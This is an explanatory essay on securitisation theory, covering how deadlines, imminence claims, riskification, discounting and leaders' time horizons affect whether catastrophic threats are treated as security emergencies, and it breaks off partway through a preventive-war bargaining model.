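# How deadlines, time horizons and claims of imminence affect whether catastrophic threats are treated as security emergencies

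## What securitisation is and how time enters a warning

Securitisation is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside normal politics. The term comes from the study of international relations. The Copenhagen School, a group of researchers at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, developed it from the late 1980s onwards. Others have since applied it to migration, religion, epidemics and the climate as well as to war.

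People who warn of a catastrophe usually say or imply when it will come and how long there is to act. Such statements may help turn the danger into a security matter, or only move it up a government's agenda. They may also discredit the speaker once the date has passed. Whether a claim about time was true, whether an audience accepted it and what anyone then did are separate questions, because people can go to war over a false claim of imminent attack or disregard a sound forecast.

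### The Copenhagen School's account

The theory grew out of a debate over what counts as a security issue. As the Cold War ended, some scholars wanted to limit the subject to military force, while others wanted to add poverty, migration and the environment. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver objected that if security covers everything politically desirable, the word no longer distinguishes security issues from other political goals. He proposed studying what people do when they call something a security issue.

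Here Wæver borrowed from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who had pointed out that some sentences perform an action, which philosophers call a speech act. Someone who says "I do" at a wedding, names a ship or leaves a watch to a brother in a will changes something by speaking, and it makes little sense to ask whether the sentence was true. On Wæver's account, a minister who calls an issue a security matter likewise claims a special right to use whatever means will block the threat, whether or not the threat is real. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) illustrates this with road deaths. Far more people die in traffic than in terrorist attacks, yet governments have suspended civil rights and gone to war over terrorism.

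In *Security*, Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde (1998) turned this idea into a full theory. The securitising actor is whoever makes the claim, usually someone in authority. The referent object is what the actor says is in danger and has a right to survive, such as a state, a national identity, an economy or even a local species. The existential threat is whatever the actor says could destroy it. The audience is those whose acceptance the actor needs, such as a parliament, a public or allied governments. Exceptional measures are steps that people would not tolerate, or the rules would not permit, in ordinary times. A securitising move is an attempt to present an issue in this way, and it can fail.

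Baele and Thomson's *Securitization Theory* recounts how Emmanuel Macron responded to Covid-19 in March 2020 by declaring France to be at war and calling his measures necessary to protect citizens and the cohesion of the nation. Macron was the securitising actor, the virus the threat, French citizens and the nation the referent objects, and the public the audience. Curfews and lockdowns followed similar speeches across the world. Swedish leaders largely avoided such language and appealed to individual responsibility instead.

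Wæver wanted "less security, more politics", because securitisation gives more power to those who already hold it and limits debate. He also insisted that a leader who tries to securitise an issue takes a risk. His example of failure is Eastern Europe in 1989. The regimes there had long justified repression as the defence of order, but by the final crisis the elites had lost confidence in that justification and nobody invoked it.

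Most early work on securitisation concerned states. *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009) added the term "macrosecuritisation" for securitisation on a global scale. It proposed four candidates: the Cold War, the campaign against nuclear weapons, climate change and the war on terror. The cases that matter most here have all of humanity as the referent object. Most legal systems have rules for who may declare a national emergency and what powers follow, but humanity has no parliament. An international declaration of a climate emergency records that a threat exists and is serious, but it gives no official any new power.

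### "Now, or it will be too late"

Wæver put urgency first in his list of what sets security problems apart, ahead of the claim to extraordinary means and the danger to sovereignty. Later definitions kept urgency. In one that Stritzel (2007) quotes from a 2003 book by Buzan and Wæver, successful securitisation enables "a call for urgent and exceptional measures".

Wæver first argues that a threat to a state's existence must come before issues such as schools and pensions, because every other question becomes irrelevant if the state ceases to exist as a sovereign unit. This priority does not yet show that anyone must act this month. A danger to national survival forty years away could outrank everything else and still leave time for several elections, a commission of inquiry and a treaty. To justify suspending the rules, a speaker must also claim that ordinary politics is too slow to deal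 with the danger. Speakers seldom had to spell this out for military threats, because everyone knew that armies can move fast. Wæver draws on Buzan's observation that military threats held first place partly because they emerged so quickly.

The demand to act before it is too late also implies that there is still time. This implication gets less attention, but it is essential, because exceptional measures are justified only if they can still work. Wæver distinguishes security, in which there is a threat and some measure against it, from insecurity, in which there is a threat and no response. Someone who says that catastrophe is unavoidable is describing insecurity and has no reason to ask for special powers. The securitising actor therefore has to persuade people that action can still work but soon will not.

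Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) argue in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* that calling a threat existential already suggests that whatever is threatened may have only a finite time left. They think this helps explain why attempts to securitise nuclear weapons and climate change for humanity as a whole have failed. In their view, the system of sovereign states depends on the assumption that time goes on indefinitely, and policymakers tend to reinterpret such threats as things humanity can live with.

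Scholars dispute how much immediacy securitisation theory requires. *What kind of theory* asked securitisation scholars what status time has if securitisation requires leaders to act at once, and whether the theory can incorporate the analysis of risk. Some critics prefer the term riskification, which means treating an issue as a possible future harm and managing it through precaution.

### Urgency without securitisation, and three tests

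Political urgency is pressure to act soon on an issue, with or without exceptional measures. Most urgent business is handled within the ordinary rules, as when a legislature sits through the night to pass a budget before the money runs out. In Floyd's *When is securitization morally required*, politicising an issue means putting concrete but ordinary measures in place, and a duty to securitise arises only after feasible and less harmful options have demonstrably failed.

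Officials can also put security measures in place without any leader first declaring a threat to survival, as in the research Baele and Thomson describe on border fences and on the linking of police and civilian databases. Alarm, acceptance and action therefore do not always occur together, so researchers need to test separately whether someone made a securitising move, whether the relevant audience accepted it, and whether exceptional measures followed.

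To make a securitising move, a speaker must name something whose survival is at stake and ask for more than routine handling. Calling a problem grave or a priority is not enough, because nearly every political speech would then qualify.

Acceptance is much harder to establish. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016), in *‘Securitization’ revisited*, point out that the original theory makes success depend on the audience but gives researchers very little help in telling when an audience has agreed. The 1998 book requires only that the argument resonate enough for emergency measures to be justifiable. One proposal is to treat a change of policy as the sign of acceptance, but policies change by degrees, and this test would not separate acceptance from the adoption of measures. A better approach is to ask which audience had the power to authorise action. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka cite work on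 Britain in 2003, when Tony Blair failed to win public opinion for the invasion of Iraq but won the vote in Parliament. He lacked the moral backing that public support would have given him, but Parliament gave him a formal mandate, and the invasion went ahead. The move counts as successful even though the stockpiles of banned weapons at the centre of the case for war turned out not to exist.

Scholars disagree about whether exceptional measures are part of securitisation or only a possible result of it. Floyd, in *Extraordinary or Ordinary Emergency Measures*, takes the Copenhagen School to count a securitisation as successful only when extraordinary measures are adopted, and sees a difficulty in this because many security policies are ordinary. The 1998 wording about resonance suggests a less demanding test. Recording acceptance and measures separately avoids having to settle the disagreement.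 Floyd's *Symposium introduction* contains a usable standard for what counts as exceptional: measures that most reasonable people would consider unacceptable without such a threat, largely because of the harm or violence they involve.

Some cases are hard to classify even with that standard. In September 2014 Barack Obama called the Ebola epidemic a potential threat to global security, made it a national security priority and sent the army to set up a command centre in Liberia. Baele and Thomson treat this as a clear case of securitisation with extraordinary, militaristic measures. But Obama compared the deployment to the American response to the earthquake in Haiti, and few people would object to soldiers organising medical logistics in normal times. By Floyd's standard, the deployment looks more like urgent policy carried out by soldiers than like securitisation.

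### The parts of a claim about time

Temporal framing is what a warning says or implies about when harm will come, how fast, and how long there is to act. It has at least five parts, and a speaker can be right about one and wrong about another. Suppose engineers are worried about an old earth dam above a town.

| Part | What it concerns | In the case of the dam |
|---|---|---|
| Date of harm | When the damage occurs | The dam will fail in the spring flood, ten months from now |
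| Speed of onset | How quickly the harm unfolds once it starts | It will collapse within an hour, with no slow leak beforehand |
| Point of no return | When the harm becomes unstoppable | Once water pours over the top and cuts into the bank, nobody can close the gap |
| Action deadline | The last moment to start a remedy that still works | A new spillway takes seven months to build, so work must begin within three |
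| Duration of the emergency | How long the exceptional situation lasts | The mayor may commandeer diggers until the flood season ends |

The point of no return and the action deadline are easy to confuse, but here they are about seven months apart. The point of no return depends on the physics of the dam, while the action deadline depends on the builders and changes if they find a quicker method. Imminence is a separate claim that harm is about to occur and there is no time for other means. The engineers have not claimed this, only that the flood is most of a year away and that the town should start digging soon.

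Real warnings tend to include only some of these parts. In his remarks on Ebola, Obama made the global danger conditional on the affected countries breaking down, but he gave no date. Atomic scientists use the Doomsday Clock to show how near they think humanity is to catastrophe, but it gives no date either. Duration is perhaps the easiest part to leave out, but it matters because people may accept a measure for six weeks that they would refuse for ten years.

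### Working out an action deadline

The calculation behind the dam example is simple:

*action deadline = expected date of harm − time the remedy needs*

A danger can be urgent without being imminent, because urgency also depends on how long the remedy takes. Suppose one danger will do its damage in 20 years and its remedy takes 18 years, which leaves 2 years in which to start. Another will strike in 3 years, but its remedy takes only 6 months, which leaves 2.5 years. The first danger is more urgent by half a year. A speaker who calls it imminent, hoping to get people to act, is making a false claim when it would be true to call it urgent.

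A short deadline does not by itself justify exceptional measures either. Suppose an ordinary law takes a year to pass. A government could pass one with a year to spare for the 20-year danger, and with a year and a half to spare for the 3-year danger. But if a third danger is six months away and its remedy takes two months, the government has only four months to decide, and an ordinary law would come eight months too late. The argument for bypassing normal procedure has some force in this case. In general, the argument from lack of time holds when ordinary politics cannot reach a decision before the action deadline.

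Exceptional powers can also shorten the time a remedy takes. Baele and Thomson mention Donald Trump's April 2020 order placing the production of medical supplies under the coordination of two cabinet secretaries. If such an order speeds up the factories, it makes the action deadline later. For the 20-year danger, though, a government that relied on emergency powers throughout the remedy would need them for 18 years, and it is hard to see how powers that last so long remain exceptional. Leaders may also want such powers for reasons unrelated to speed. Wæver warned that those in power can always try to use securitisation to gain control over an issue.

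The formula is unreliable when the expected date is an average of very different possible dates. Suppose the first danger is equally likely to strike in 10 years or in 30. The average is still 20, and subtracting 18 still gives a deadline 2 years from now. But the deadline passed 8 years ago if the harm comes in year 10, and is 12 years away if it comes in year 30. When the date is this uncertain, a planner does better to ask how early the harm could plausibly come and whether a faster, partial remedy exists for that case, accepting that the work may later look premature.

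## Must a security threat be presented as immediate?

Planners often cannot say when a harm will come, so it matters whether a threat must be presented as immediate to be securitised. Critical Legal Thinking gives the usual statement of the classical view, in which a securitising actor constructs something as "an immediate and existential threat" and so makes emergency measures legitimate. Other summaries leave out immediacy. The definition in McDonald's *Securitization and the Construction of Security* (2008) includes survival, consent and emergency measures but does not require the harm to come soon.

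The two versions differ less than they seem to, because "immediate" can describe either the harm or the action needed to prevent it. Wæver's "now, or it will be too late" describes the action. A speaker could say this about a harm forty years away if the remedy would take about forty years. The classical view excludes only speakers who call a danger mortal but say there is plenty of time to act.

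In this form, the view that security threats must be presented as immediate is hard to dismiss. The claim that time is short rules out leaving the problem to ordinary law, and requiring that claim helps researchers distinguish security issues from issues that are merely important. Without this requirement, soil quality, birth rates and public debt could all count as security issues as soon as somebody connected them with national survival.

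### Threats built up over years

McDonald objects that the theory ties securitisation to a single moment, when it is often unclear which one. In the British case for invading Iraq, the moment could be when Blair publicly presented Saddam Hussein's weapons programme as an imminent threat, when Parliament voted, or when the troops went in. The Copenhagen School's own texts differ on this. In their 2003 book, Buzan and Wæver look for securitisation in the emergency measures.

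Some issues may have no such moment. McDonald cites Didier Bigo, a political sociologist who studies police and border agencies. On Bigo's account, immigration became a security matter as the police and the military increasingly handled it through surveillance and routine border controls, without anyone having to announce that a catastrophe was near.

McDonald's main example is Australia. In August 2001 a cargo ship, the *Tampa*, rescued more than 400 asylum-seekers trying to reach the country by boat. The government sent the military to blockade the ship and set aside parts of international refugee law, while senior figures described asylum-seekers as an immediate threat to security. The securitising move, the audience's consent and the extraordinary measures all came within about two months. Yet Pauline Hanson, a right-wing nationalist politician, had campaigned against immigration since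 the mid-1990s, and the state had already set up detention centres. McDonald suggests that those years may have helped make a securitisation possible in 2001, or that asylum-seekers may have gradually become a security threat well before the ship arrived.

The first reading fits the case better. The earlier campaign helps to explain why the public was receptive, but not why a blockade began that August. A defender of the classical view can also count the earlier history among the "facilitating conditions", the Copenhagen School's term for circumstances that help a move succeed. McDonald fairly replies that the school mentions these conditions without building them into its theory, but that is a reason to develop the theory rather than drop it. Bigo's cases are a stronger objection to the classical view, because they contain no sudden change that a speech could explain.

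### Dangers that exist whether or not anyone names them

Heikki Patomäki, a scholar of world politics, argued in the 2015 forum *What kind of theory* that the theory has no proper place for real future dangers or for the structural changes that may produce them. Researchers who use it study what happens when someone calls something a threat. They can therefore treat a well-founded warning about 2050 the same way as an invented one, and they have no reason to study a danger that nobody has yet called a threat.

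Patomäki sees securitisation as "a particular and limited-scale social mechanism" (quoted in Duck of Minerva's *Securitization Forum*). Vuori (2025), in *Securitization as a context-changing speech act*, associates him with a causal diagram in which certain conditions lead to securitisation, which then leads to certain effects, typically exceptional measures. Wæver rejects such diagrams. He thinks politics can produce something that prior conditions did not determine, and that nobody could hold a leader responsible for deciding to invoke security if social causes fully explained the decision.

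Patomäki's point is persuasive for claims about time in particular, although it is a little unfair to fault Wæver for lacking a method for deciding which dangers are real, since he never offered one. Unlike the "I do" of a wedding, "we have three months" is either true or false, and engineers or epidemiologists may be able to say which. A researcher who studies only the performance will not notice when an audience accepts a baseless deadline or rejects a sound one.

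On the forum's question of whether the theory could absorb the analysis of risk, Olaf Corry had already argued for keeping the two apart.

### Threat, risk and ordinary politics

Some writers on risk had suggested that risk was the new form of security, in which governments make exceptional measures permanent and apply them to dangers that are hypothetical or less than existential. Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, thought that this made the concept of securitisation imprecise, and proposed riskification as a separate kind of speech act. In his account, threats are direct causes of harm, such as an army massing at the border, while risks are conditions that make harm possible. A country's dependence on one foreign gas pipeline is a risk because it could lead to serious harm, though it may never do so. People defend themselves against threats, but they govern risks by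 making whatever they value less vulnerable over the long term.

Threats and risks also differ in their time frames. Morsut and Engen (2023), in *Interfacing risk logic, riskification, and risk governance*, describe a threat as a concrete danger with a clear source and a time frame, which calls for urgent action. Harm from a risk may come from many sources at an uncertain time in the future, and no direct response is available. So on Corry's scheme, the classical theorists can be right that securitisation needs urgency even if, as their critics say, much security policy proceeds without it.

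In *Variations of riskification* (2024), Barquet, Morsut and colleagues add normal policymaking as a third type, with education policy as their comparison. One of the places they studied is Dordrecht, a Dutch city of about 120,000 people on an island between rivers near the sea. The table shows three hypothetical ways Dordrecht's officials could treat the same flood danger. "Grammar" here means what speakers assert, "imperative" what they ask for, and "effects" what becomes legitimate if the audience agrees.

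| | Threat | Risk | Normal politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | A storm surge could destroy the city this winter | Low streets, old pumps and nearby rivers make serious damage possible at some point | Flood protection is one public service among many |
| Imperative | Keep the water out by any means | Make the city less vulnerable and keep watching | Decide how much protection to pay for |
| Effects | Soldiers on the dykes, evacuation by order, building land seized without the usual hearings | Permanent monitoring, safety margins and building rules, largely in the hands of specialists | A budget vote, which the next council may reverse |
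| Time | Weeks or months, after which the emergency ends | No date for the harm and no end to the work | The budget year and the election calendar |

The middle column is milder than the first in some respects but not all. A risk programme suspends no laws, but it also has no natural end, because the chance of a flood never falls to zero. Barquet and colleagues warn that constantly presenting danger as part of everyday life may lead to wider controls on the population, introduced far from public view. Someone worried about democracy might therefore prefer a short, highly visible emergency.

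In practice, the cities tended to treat climate change as a risk. Barquet and colleagues read local plans and interviewed officials and other informants in Dordrecht, in Halmstad in Sweden, and in Stavanger and Bergen in Norway. The cities' approaches varied, partly with local memories of past disasters, but all four treated climate risk in a technical way that took the politics out of it. The researchers also suspect that the limited urgency of this approach discourages bolder measures. But four well-governed northern European cities are a narrow base for a general claim, and rich places with long experience of water management would be expected to treat floods as a technical matter anyway.

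The separation is less clear at the international level. *Politics for the day after tomorrow* describes a global climate debate full of apocalyptic language that rarely leads to exceptional measures and mostly leads to piecemeal, technocratic ones. The paper attributes this to the politics of apocalypse, which combines the logic of security with that of risk. Morsut and Rhinard (2025), in *The collective securitisation of climate change*, found a similar mixture in 388 United Nations and European Union documents dating from 1972 to 2023. The UN first approached climate change as a long-term risk, and its approach influenced EU climate adaptation policy. The EU then occasionally brought the language of threat back into the UN. Morsut and Rhinard separate the wording, who has authority (scientific experts or higher-level and sometimes military officials) and the policy tools, which is sensible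 because the wording can belong to one type and the tools to another.

Covid-19 shows how easily risks and threats can be confused. Morsut and Engen use lockdowns and compulsory masks to illustrate riskification, arguing that the authorities explained these serious measures openly and the public regarded them as legitimate. But Macron justified France's measures in the language of war. Openness cannot distinguish risks from threats, because a government can also explain an emergency decree openly. A better test is whether the measure suspended rights that people normally have, and by that test lockdowns count as a response to a threat.

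### The attack that is certain to come but has no date

After 11 September 2001, governments presented terrorism as a threat that was neither clearly immediate nor clearly distant. Stockdale (2016), in *Catastrophic Futures, Precarious Presents & Temporal Politics of (In)security*, draws on Claudia Aradau, Rens van Munster and Ben Anderson, who study how governments act on uncertain futures. They describe officials presenting the "next attack" as a catastrophe that is certain to happen, at a time nobody can know.

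A major attack can be unlikely in any one year and still be very likely over several decades. If the chance is 10 per cent each year, independently of other years, the chance of at least one attack in thirty years is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 per cent. A warning that an attack will come eventually is very hard to discredit, because no single quiet year contradicts it. And if the attack could come on any day without notice, waiting is never safe. An undated danger can therefore permanently meet the classical requirement of "now, or it will be too late".

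Governments act on such futures in at least three ways, which Anderson calls precaution, pre-emption and preparedness. Under precaution, officials restrain a process already under way before the damage becomes irreversible, even though the science is unsettled, as when they limit the use of a suspect chemical. To do this they need some idea of where the point of no return lies. Under pre-emption, they act against a danger that has not yet taken shape, for instance by detaining someone who might one day become an attacker. They need only think that the harm is possible, so pre-emption is hard to reconcile with the traditional law of anticipatory self-defence, under which an attack must be imminent. Under preparedness, officials assume that the event will happen and try to limit the consequences with stockpiles, drills and spare hospital beds. They can do this without knowing the date, and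 they seldom need exceptional powers.

Stockdale focuses mainly on pre-emption. In one case, Canadian police arrested Mohamed Hersi in March 2011 as he tried to board a flight from Toronto to Cairo. They alleged that he planned to train in Somalia with the militant group Al-Shabaab, but acknowledged that their investigation did not indicate a direct threat to Canada at that time. A court convicted Hersi of attempting to participate in terrorist activity and sentenced him to ten years, the maximum. Stockdale also discusses the American no-fly list. In a 2015 court case, Justice Department officials described listing decisions as predictive judgements about who may be a threat. A former CIA analyst testified that there was no sign the government had tested whether those predictions were scientifically valid.

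Stockdale concludes that pre-emption logically leads to exceptional power, because nobody can prove themselves innocent of something they have not yet done, so the decision passes to whoever imagines the future for the state. That seems too strong, since Hersi had a trial and, as Stockdale notes, liberal legal systems have long allowed arrests for conspiracy before any attack. The no-fly list is better evidence, because officials restricted people's travel based on forecasts that nobody had checked. At the least, governments can obtain unusual powers against a harm without saying when they expect it.

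Distance may even help a securitising move. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues this about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. People who work with commercial AI products can judge frightening stories about them against their own experience. Nobody has everyday experience of the more abstract threat, so stories about it meet little resistance. This is a plausible explanation of why people might not object, but it does not explain why they would act quickly, since an audience can agree that something threatens its survival and still do nothing about it for years.

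### Warnings that alter later warnings

Two recent revisions of the theory put less weight on the single moment. Vuori starts from Austin's distinction between what people do *in* saying something and what they do *by* saying it. A minister who calls an issue a security matter claims certain rights and duties in saying so, and may also frighten people by saying so. The claim follows from shared conventions, and a listener can recognise it from the words and the setting. But the minister cannot guarantee that people will be frightened, because that depends on the listeners.

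Vuori argues that a securitising move changes the situation in which later speakers act, even if it fails. He therefore rejects changed behaviour as a test of success. A public may be terrified but grant nothing, and a parliament may grant powers that no official uses. He also distinguishes audiences that give moral support from those that can confer powers, as in Blair's case.

McDonald's gradual build-up fits this version of the theory well. Ten years of failed warnings about asylum-seekers could create a vocabulary and a set of expectations that a later speaker can use. The same reasoning applies to deadlines. Vuori notes that listeners normally assume a speaker is sincere, but may assume the opposite after catching that speaker in a lie. A forecaster whose date passes without the predicted event has not lied, but listeners may not make that distinction. The weakness of the approach is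 that even failed warnings count as changes, so it is hard to say what a warning with no effect would look like.

Holm and Dreyer, in *Transformative securitization*, revise the theory's assumptions about what securitisation is for. In their terms, conservative securitisation aims to protect the existing order. In transformative securitisation, people present a crisis as both a threat to survival and an occasion to remake the political order. Here they draw on the philosopher Hannah Arendt's idea of natality, the human capacity to begin something new. They describe transformative securitisation along three dimensions: the initiative comes from below, the procedure is disruptive but may make politics more democratic, and the outcome is a lasting change in institutions or norms.

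Their cases are Danish and Norwegian responses to Covid-19, the war in Ukraine and climate change. Some of these responses strengthened the executive and narrowed debate. Climate change is their model of the transformative kind, because citizens' movements have demanded systemic change on behalf of future generations. In this account, there can be urgency without a short emergency, since people can demand action now to change how a society works for the next fifty years. It is less clear that every such case is securitisation. If a movement persuades a parliament to pass an ambitious climate law by the usual procedure, that is ordinary politics, even if the movement's argument is unusually alarming.

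### Observations that could decide between the positions

Evidence cannot settle the part of the dispute that is about definitions. A scholar who counts only urgent cases as securitisation will never find one without urgency. Researchers can avoid this circularity by recording what speakers said about time before looking at what governments did, and by separating claims about when harm will occur from claims about the deadline for action.

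It would count against the classical view if a parliament granted exceptional powers against a danger described as mortal, despite being told that ordinary legislation would be fast enough. Neither of the best-known cases fits this description. Counter-terrorism produced exceptional powers without a predicted date of attack, but an attack could have come at any time. Climate change has been described as a mortal danger in the distant future, and the response has mostly been piecemeal. Both cases are consistent with the idea that exceptional measures depend on a claim that waiting is dangerous, rather than a claim that the harm is near.

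They are weak evidence for it, however, because the two issues differ in many other ways. Terrorism, unlike climate change, involves enemies whom a state can arrest or kill. McDonald's *Emergency measures* (2024) sets out to explain why securitisation took the course it did for each issue, and the timing of the harm is only one possible explanation. Following a single issue over time would be more informative. Morsut and Rhinard's documents cover half a century, and a researcher could mark every stated deadline in them and check whether threat-type tools appear more often after short deadlines than after long or missing ones. Researchers could do the same with American government texts on AI.

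Testing McDonald's position requires evidence about the order of events. For the Australian case, this means yearly figures for detention places, patrols and police powers from about 1995 to 2005. If they rose steadily and the speeches of 2001 did not change the trend, the supposed turning point was mostly for show. A sharp rise after the speeches would favour the classical account, especially if the new measures needed an authority that officials had not had before. The blockade looks like a break of this kind, though the detention centres seem to be part of the trend.

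Corry's distinction can be tested on dangers that officials describe as undated conditions rather than approaching attacks. If those descriptions regularly lead to long-term precaution within the ordinary rules, riskification is worth treating as a separate concept. If they lead to suspended rights about as often as the language of threat does, the distinction describes how officials talk but doesn't help predict what they will do. Testing Patomäki's objection requires evidence from outside the speeches, such as independent estimates of how a danger has grown, to show whether governments respond to the danger itself or only to the people who warn about it.

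## Leaders' time horizons and the fear of a closing window

Whether a government acts on a warning about 2050 depends partly on how much its leaders care about 2050. Political scientists call this their time horizon. Dvir (2021), in *Shifting Horizons*, defines it as the weight decision-makers give to future outcomes compared with present ones. One of Dvir's examples is George H. W. Bush, who promised in 1988 not to raise taxes but accepted an increase in 1990 to start balancing the budget. This hurt him in the 1992 election, and the economy grew strongly under his successor.

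A long time horizon favours early action on slow dangers such as climate change. It can also make armed rivals less peaceful, because a leader who cares about the next thirty years also cares who will be stronger during them.

### Discounting the future

Economists usually describe a time horizon with a discount rate. Under exponential discounting, a benefit or harm of size V that arrives in t years counts today as

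*V / (1 + r)^t*

where r is the yearly rate. At 5 per cent, a loss of 100 in thirty years counts as about 23 today. At 1 per cent it counts as about 74. Two ministers can therefore agree on how bad a flood will be and when it will come, and still disagree about how much to spend on it now.

Many psychologists think that people's choices fit a different curve better. Under hyperbolic discounting, the same benefit or harm counts as

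*V / (1 + kt)*

where k measures impatience. The value falls steeply over the first few years and much more slowly after that.

Suppose a town can build a small flood barrier, which saves 60, or a large one, which saves 100 but is ready five years later. The table compares the barriers when the small one is ready immediately and when it is ready in 20 years, using r = 0.10 and k = 0.25.

| | Small now or large in 5 years | Small in 20 years or large in 25 |
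|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 60 against 62.1: build the large one | 8.9 against 9.2: build the large one |
| Hyperbolic | 60 against 44.4: build the small one | 10.0 against 13.8: build the large one |

A council that discounts exponentially never changes its choice of barrier. One that discounts hyperbolically plans to build the large barrier when both are far off, but switches to the small one when it is less than three and a half years away, even though the council has learned nothing new. A government can therefore make a sincere promise about a distant danger and still break it when the time comes to act.

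The two curves also give people who warn of danger different reasons to choose an early date. At the exponential rate above, bringing a harm forward by five years always adds 61 per cent to its present weight. On the hyperbolic curve, moving it from 25 years away to 20 adds only about 21 per cent, but moving it from five years away to the present more than doubles its weight. If audiences discount hyperbolically, a campaigner gains far more by arguing that the harm has already begun than by arguing that it will come in 2045 rather than 2050.

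### Thinking about distant events in the abstract

Discounting changes how much a distant event counts. Construal level theory, which the psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope developed from the late 1990s, holds that distance also changes how people think about the event. It predicts that they think of distant events abstractly, in terms of purpose, and of near events concretely, in terms of practical detail. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a friend's wedding. A year beforehand, a guest thinks of well-dressed people celebrating a couple's love. The day before, the guest thinks about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel. The theory also predicts that people judge distant plans mainly by how desirable they are and near ones mainly by how feasible they are.

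Ronald Krebs and Aaron Rapport brought the theory into the study of foreign policy in *International Relations and the Psychology of Time Horizons* (2012), which covers cooperation, preventive war and coercion. If the theory is right, governments should readily sign agreements whose obligations lie far off, because they are thinking about the purpose, and then balk as the burdens get close. In models based on discounting, by contrast, patient governments cooperate because they would lose many years of benefits by cheating, although they may also haggle longer over terms they will have to live with.

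Leaders considering a preventive war can be expected to focus on the value of being rid of a rival when they imagine the fighting as years away. As the date approaches, they should worry more about casualties, supplies and allies, and lose some of their enthusiasm. The target of a coercive threat should judge a distant punishment mainly by its severity, and a near one by whether the other side can and will carry it out.

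One of their cases is Franklin Roosevelt before and after the Munich agreement of September 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. In October 1937 Roosevelt had called in general terms for a "quarantine" of aggressor nations but offered no plan. In November 1938 he told his military advisers he wanted thousands of aircraft and the factories to build them, and in 1939 he tried to change the neutrality laws so that Britain and France could buy American weapons. Construal level theory predicts this kind of shift from principles to concrete measures as a danger comes closer. But Roosevelt also learned from Munich about Hitler's aims and about what a strong air force could achieve in a negotiation, and a president who was simply responding to that information would have behaved in much the same way.

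The other case is American planning for postwar Iraq. Military planners started work on the invasion in November 2001 and set out routes, forces and timing in great detail. The administration did not set up an office to run the country afterwards until January 2003, two months before the invasion. Senior officials talked about a free and democratic Iraq, but paid much less attention to who would guard the ministries or keep the electricity on. When General Eric Shinseki, the army's chief of staff, told Congress that the occupation might need several hundred thousand soldiers, the deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, publicly dismissed the figure.

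This looks like abstract thinking about a distant phase and concrete thinking about a near one, but distance alone probably doesn't explain it. State Department officials had already thought concretely about post-war Iraq, in a large project that covered many of the practical problems. The people in charge also had a motive for not dwelling on the occupation, since a high estimate of its cost would have weakened the case for the war.

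### How the theory has fared in replications

The psychology behind these readings now looks much weaker than it did in 2012. Calderon and colleagues repeated one of the theory's founding experiments, from Liberman and Trope's 1998 study, as part of a project in which 78 laboratories tested 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. In this experiment, 2,941 participants imagined 19 everyday actions taking place either tomorrow or next year, and chose between a description of how each action is done and one of why it is done. For example, they could describe locking a door as "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house".

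On average, people who imagined next year chose the abstract description 9.41 times, compared with 9.09 times for people who imagined tomorrow. The difference was 0.08 standard deviations (a measure of how much individuals vary), whereas the original experiment had reported a difference of 0.92. A new study would need about 4,900 participants for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect this small, and the median study in the field had 70. The project's other tests, which covered spatial distance, social distance and likelihood, did not support the theory either.

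Replication Index's *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit* (2022) had predicted the project's outcome from signs of selective reporting in the published studies, though it allowed that such a large sample might still produce a statistically significant result. The theory did just as badly in SIPS's *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a conference paper for which researchers reran 20 randomly chosen published studies with samples two and a half times as large as the originals, and 19 failed to replicate.

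*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary defending the theory against the 78-laboratory project, objects that many participants were inattentive, that some were not native speakers of the language used, and that some translations lost the meaning of the materials. It also reports a reanalysis and a new experiment that found an effect of distance in time. Inattention doesn't seem to explain much, because the estimate was still 0.08 when Calderon and colleagues removed everyone who failed a comprehension check. They also found no sign that results varied by country or language. Their most favourable analysis, which adjusts for people's tendency to prefer the abstract descriptions, gives 0.12. So there may well be an effect, but a very small one.

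The 78 laboratories tested whether distance makes people think abstractly, but the organisers deliberately left out studies of how people weigh desirability against feasibility. Krebs and Rapport's argument about foreign policy depends on that weighing. The effect of distance on it could hold up better than the rest of the theory, but it would then need another explanation, because abstraction was supposed to be the cause.

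Halevy and Berson (2022), in *Thinking about the distant future promotes the prospects of peace*, report a large effect of temporal distance in a setting closer to international politics. In six experiments, people expected peace between groups more when they thought about the distant future than when they thought about the near future. Halevy and Berson explain this partly by construal level, the theory that people think about distant events more abstractly, which suits an abstract idea like peace. A simpler explanation is that a conflict that has lasted for decades probably won't end next month but has many more chances to end over the next thirty years.

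Construal level theory is no longer well enough established to explain why leaders neglect distant dangers. Other possible explanations are hyperbolic discounting, motives for ignoring the dangers, and ignorance of the future, and at least the first two lead to different predictions.

### Why a weakening state may prefer war now

A different body of theory assumes that leaders think clearly about the future. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon tries to explain why such leaders still go to war. War destroys lives and property, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. One reason they may fail to reach it is that neither side can commit itself to keeping it. No court can make states honor a treaty, and a state that grows stronger can demand better terms later.

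This is the logic of preventive war, in which a state fights to stop a rival from gaining power. In a pre-emptive war, the state believes an attack is imminent and tries to strike first. Fearon thinks preventive motives have mattered more in practice, and quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

To see how the time horizon matters, suppose two states dispute a province worth 1 in every period. The first state would win a war now with probability 0.6, but only with probability 0.4 from the next period on. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 per period from then on, and the winner keeps the province permanently. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of receiving 1 in the next period, so δ = 1/(1 + r), where r is the discount rate.

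If the first state fights now, it can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 in every period. The total value is

*war now = 0.5 / (1 − δ)*

If it keeps the peace, the most its rival can offer is the whole province for this period. After that the rival is stronger and will offer only as much as the first state could get by fighting, which is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 per period. So

*peace now = 1 + 0.3δ / (1 − δ), at most*

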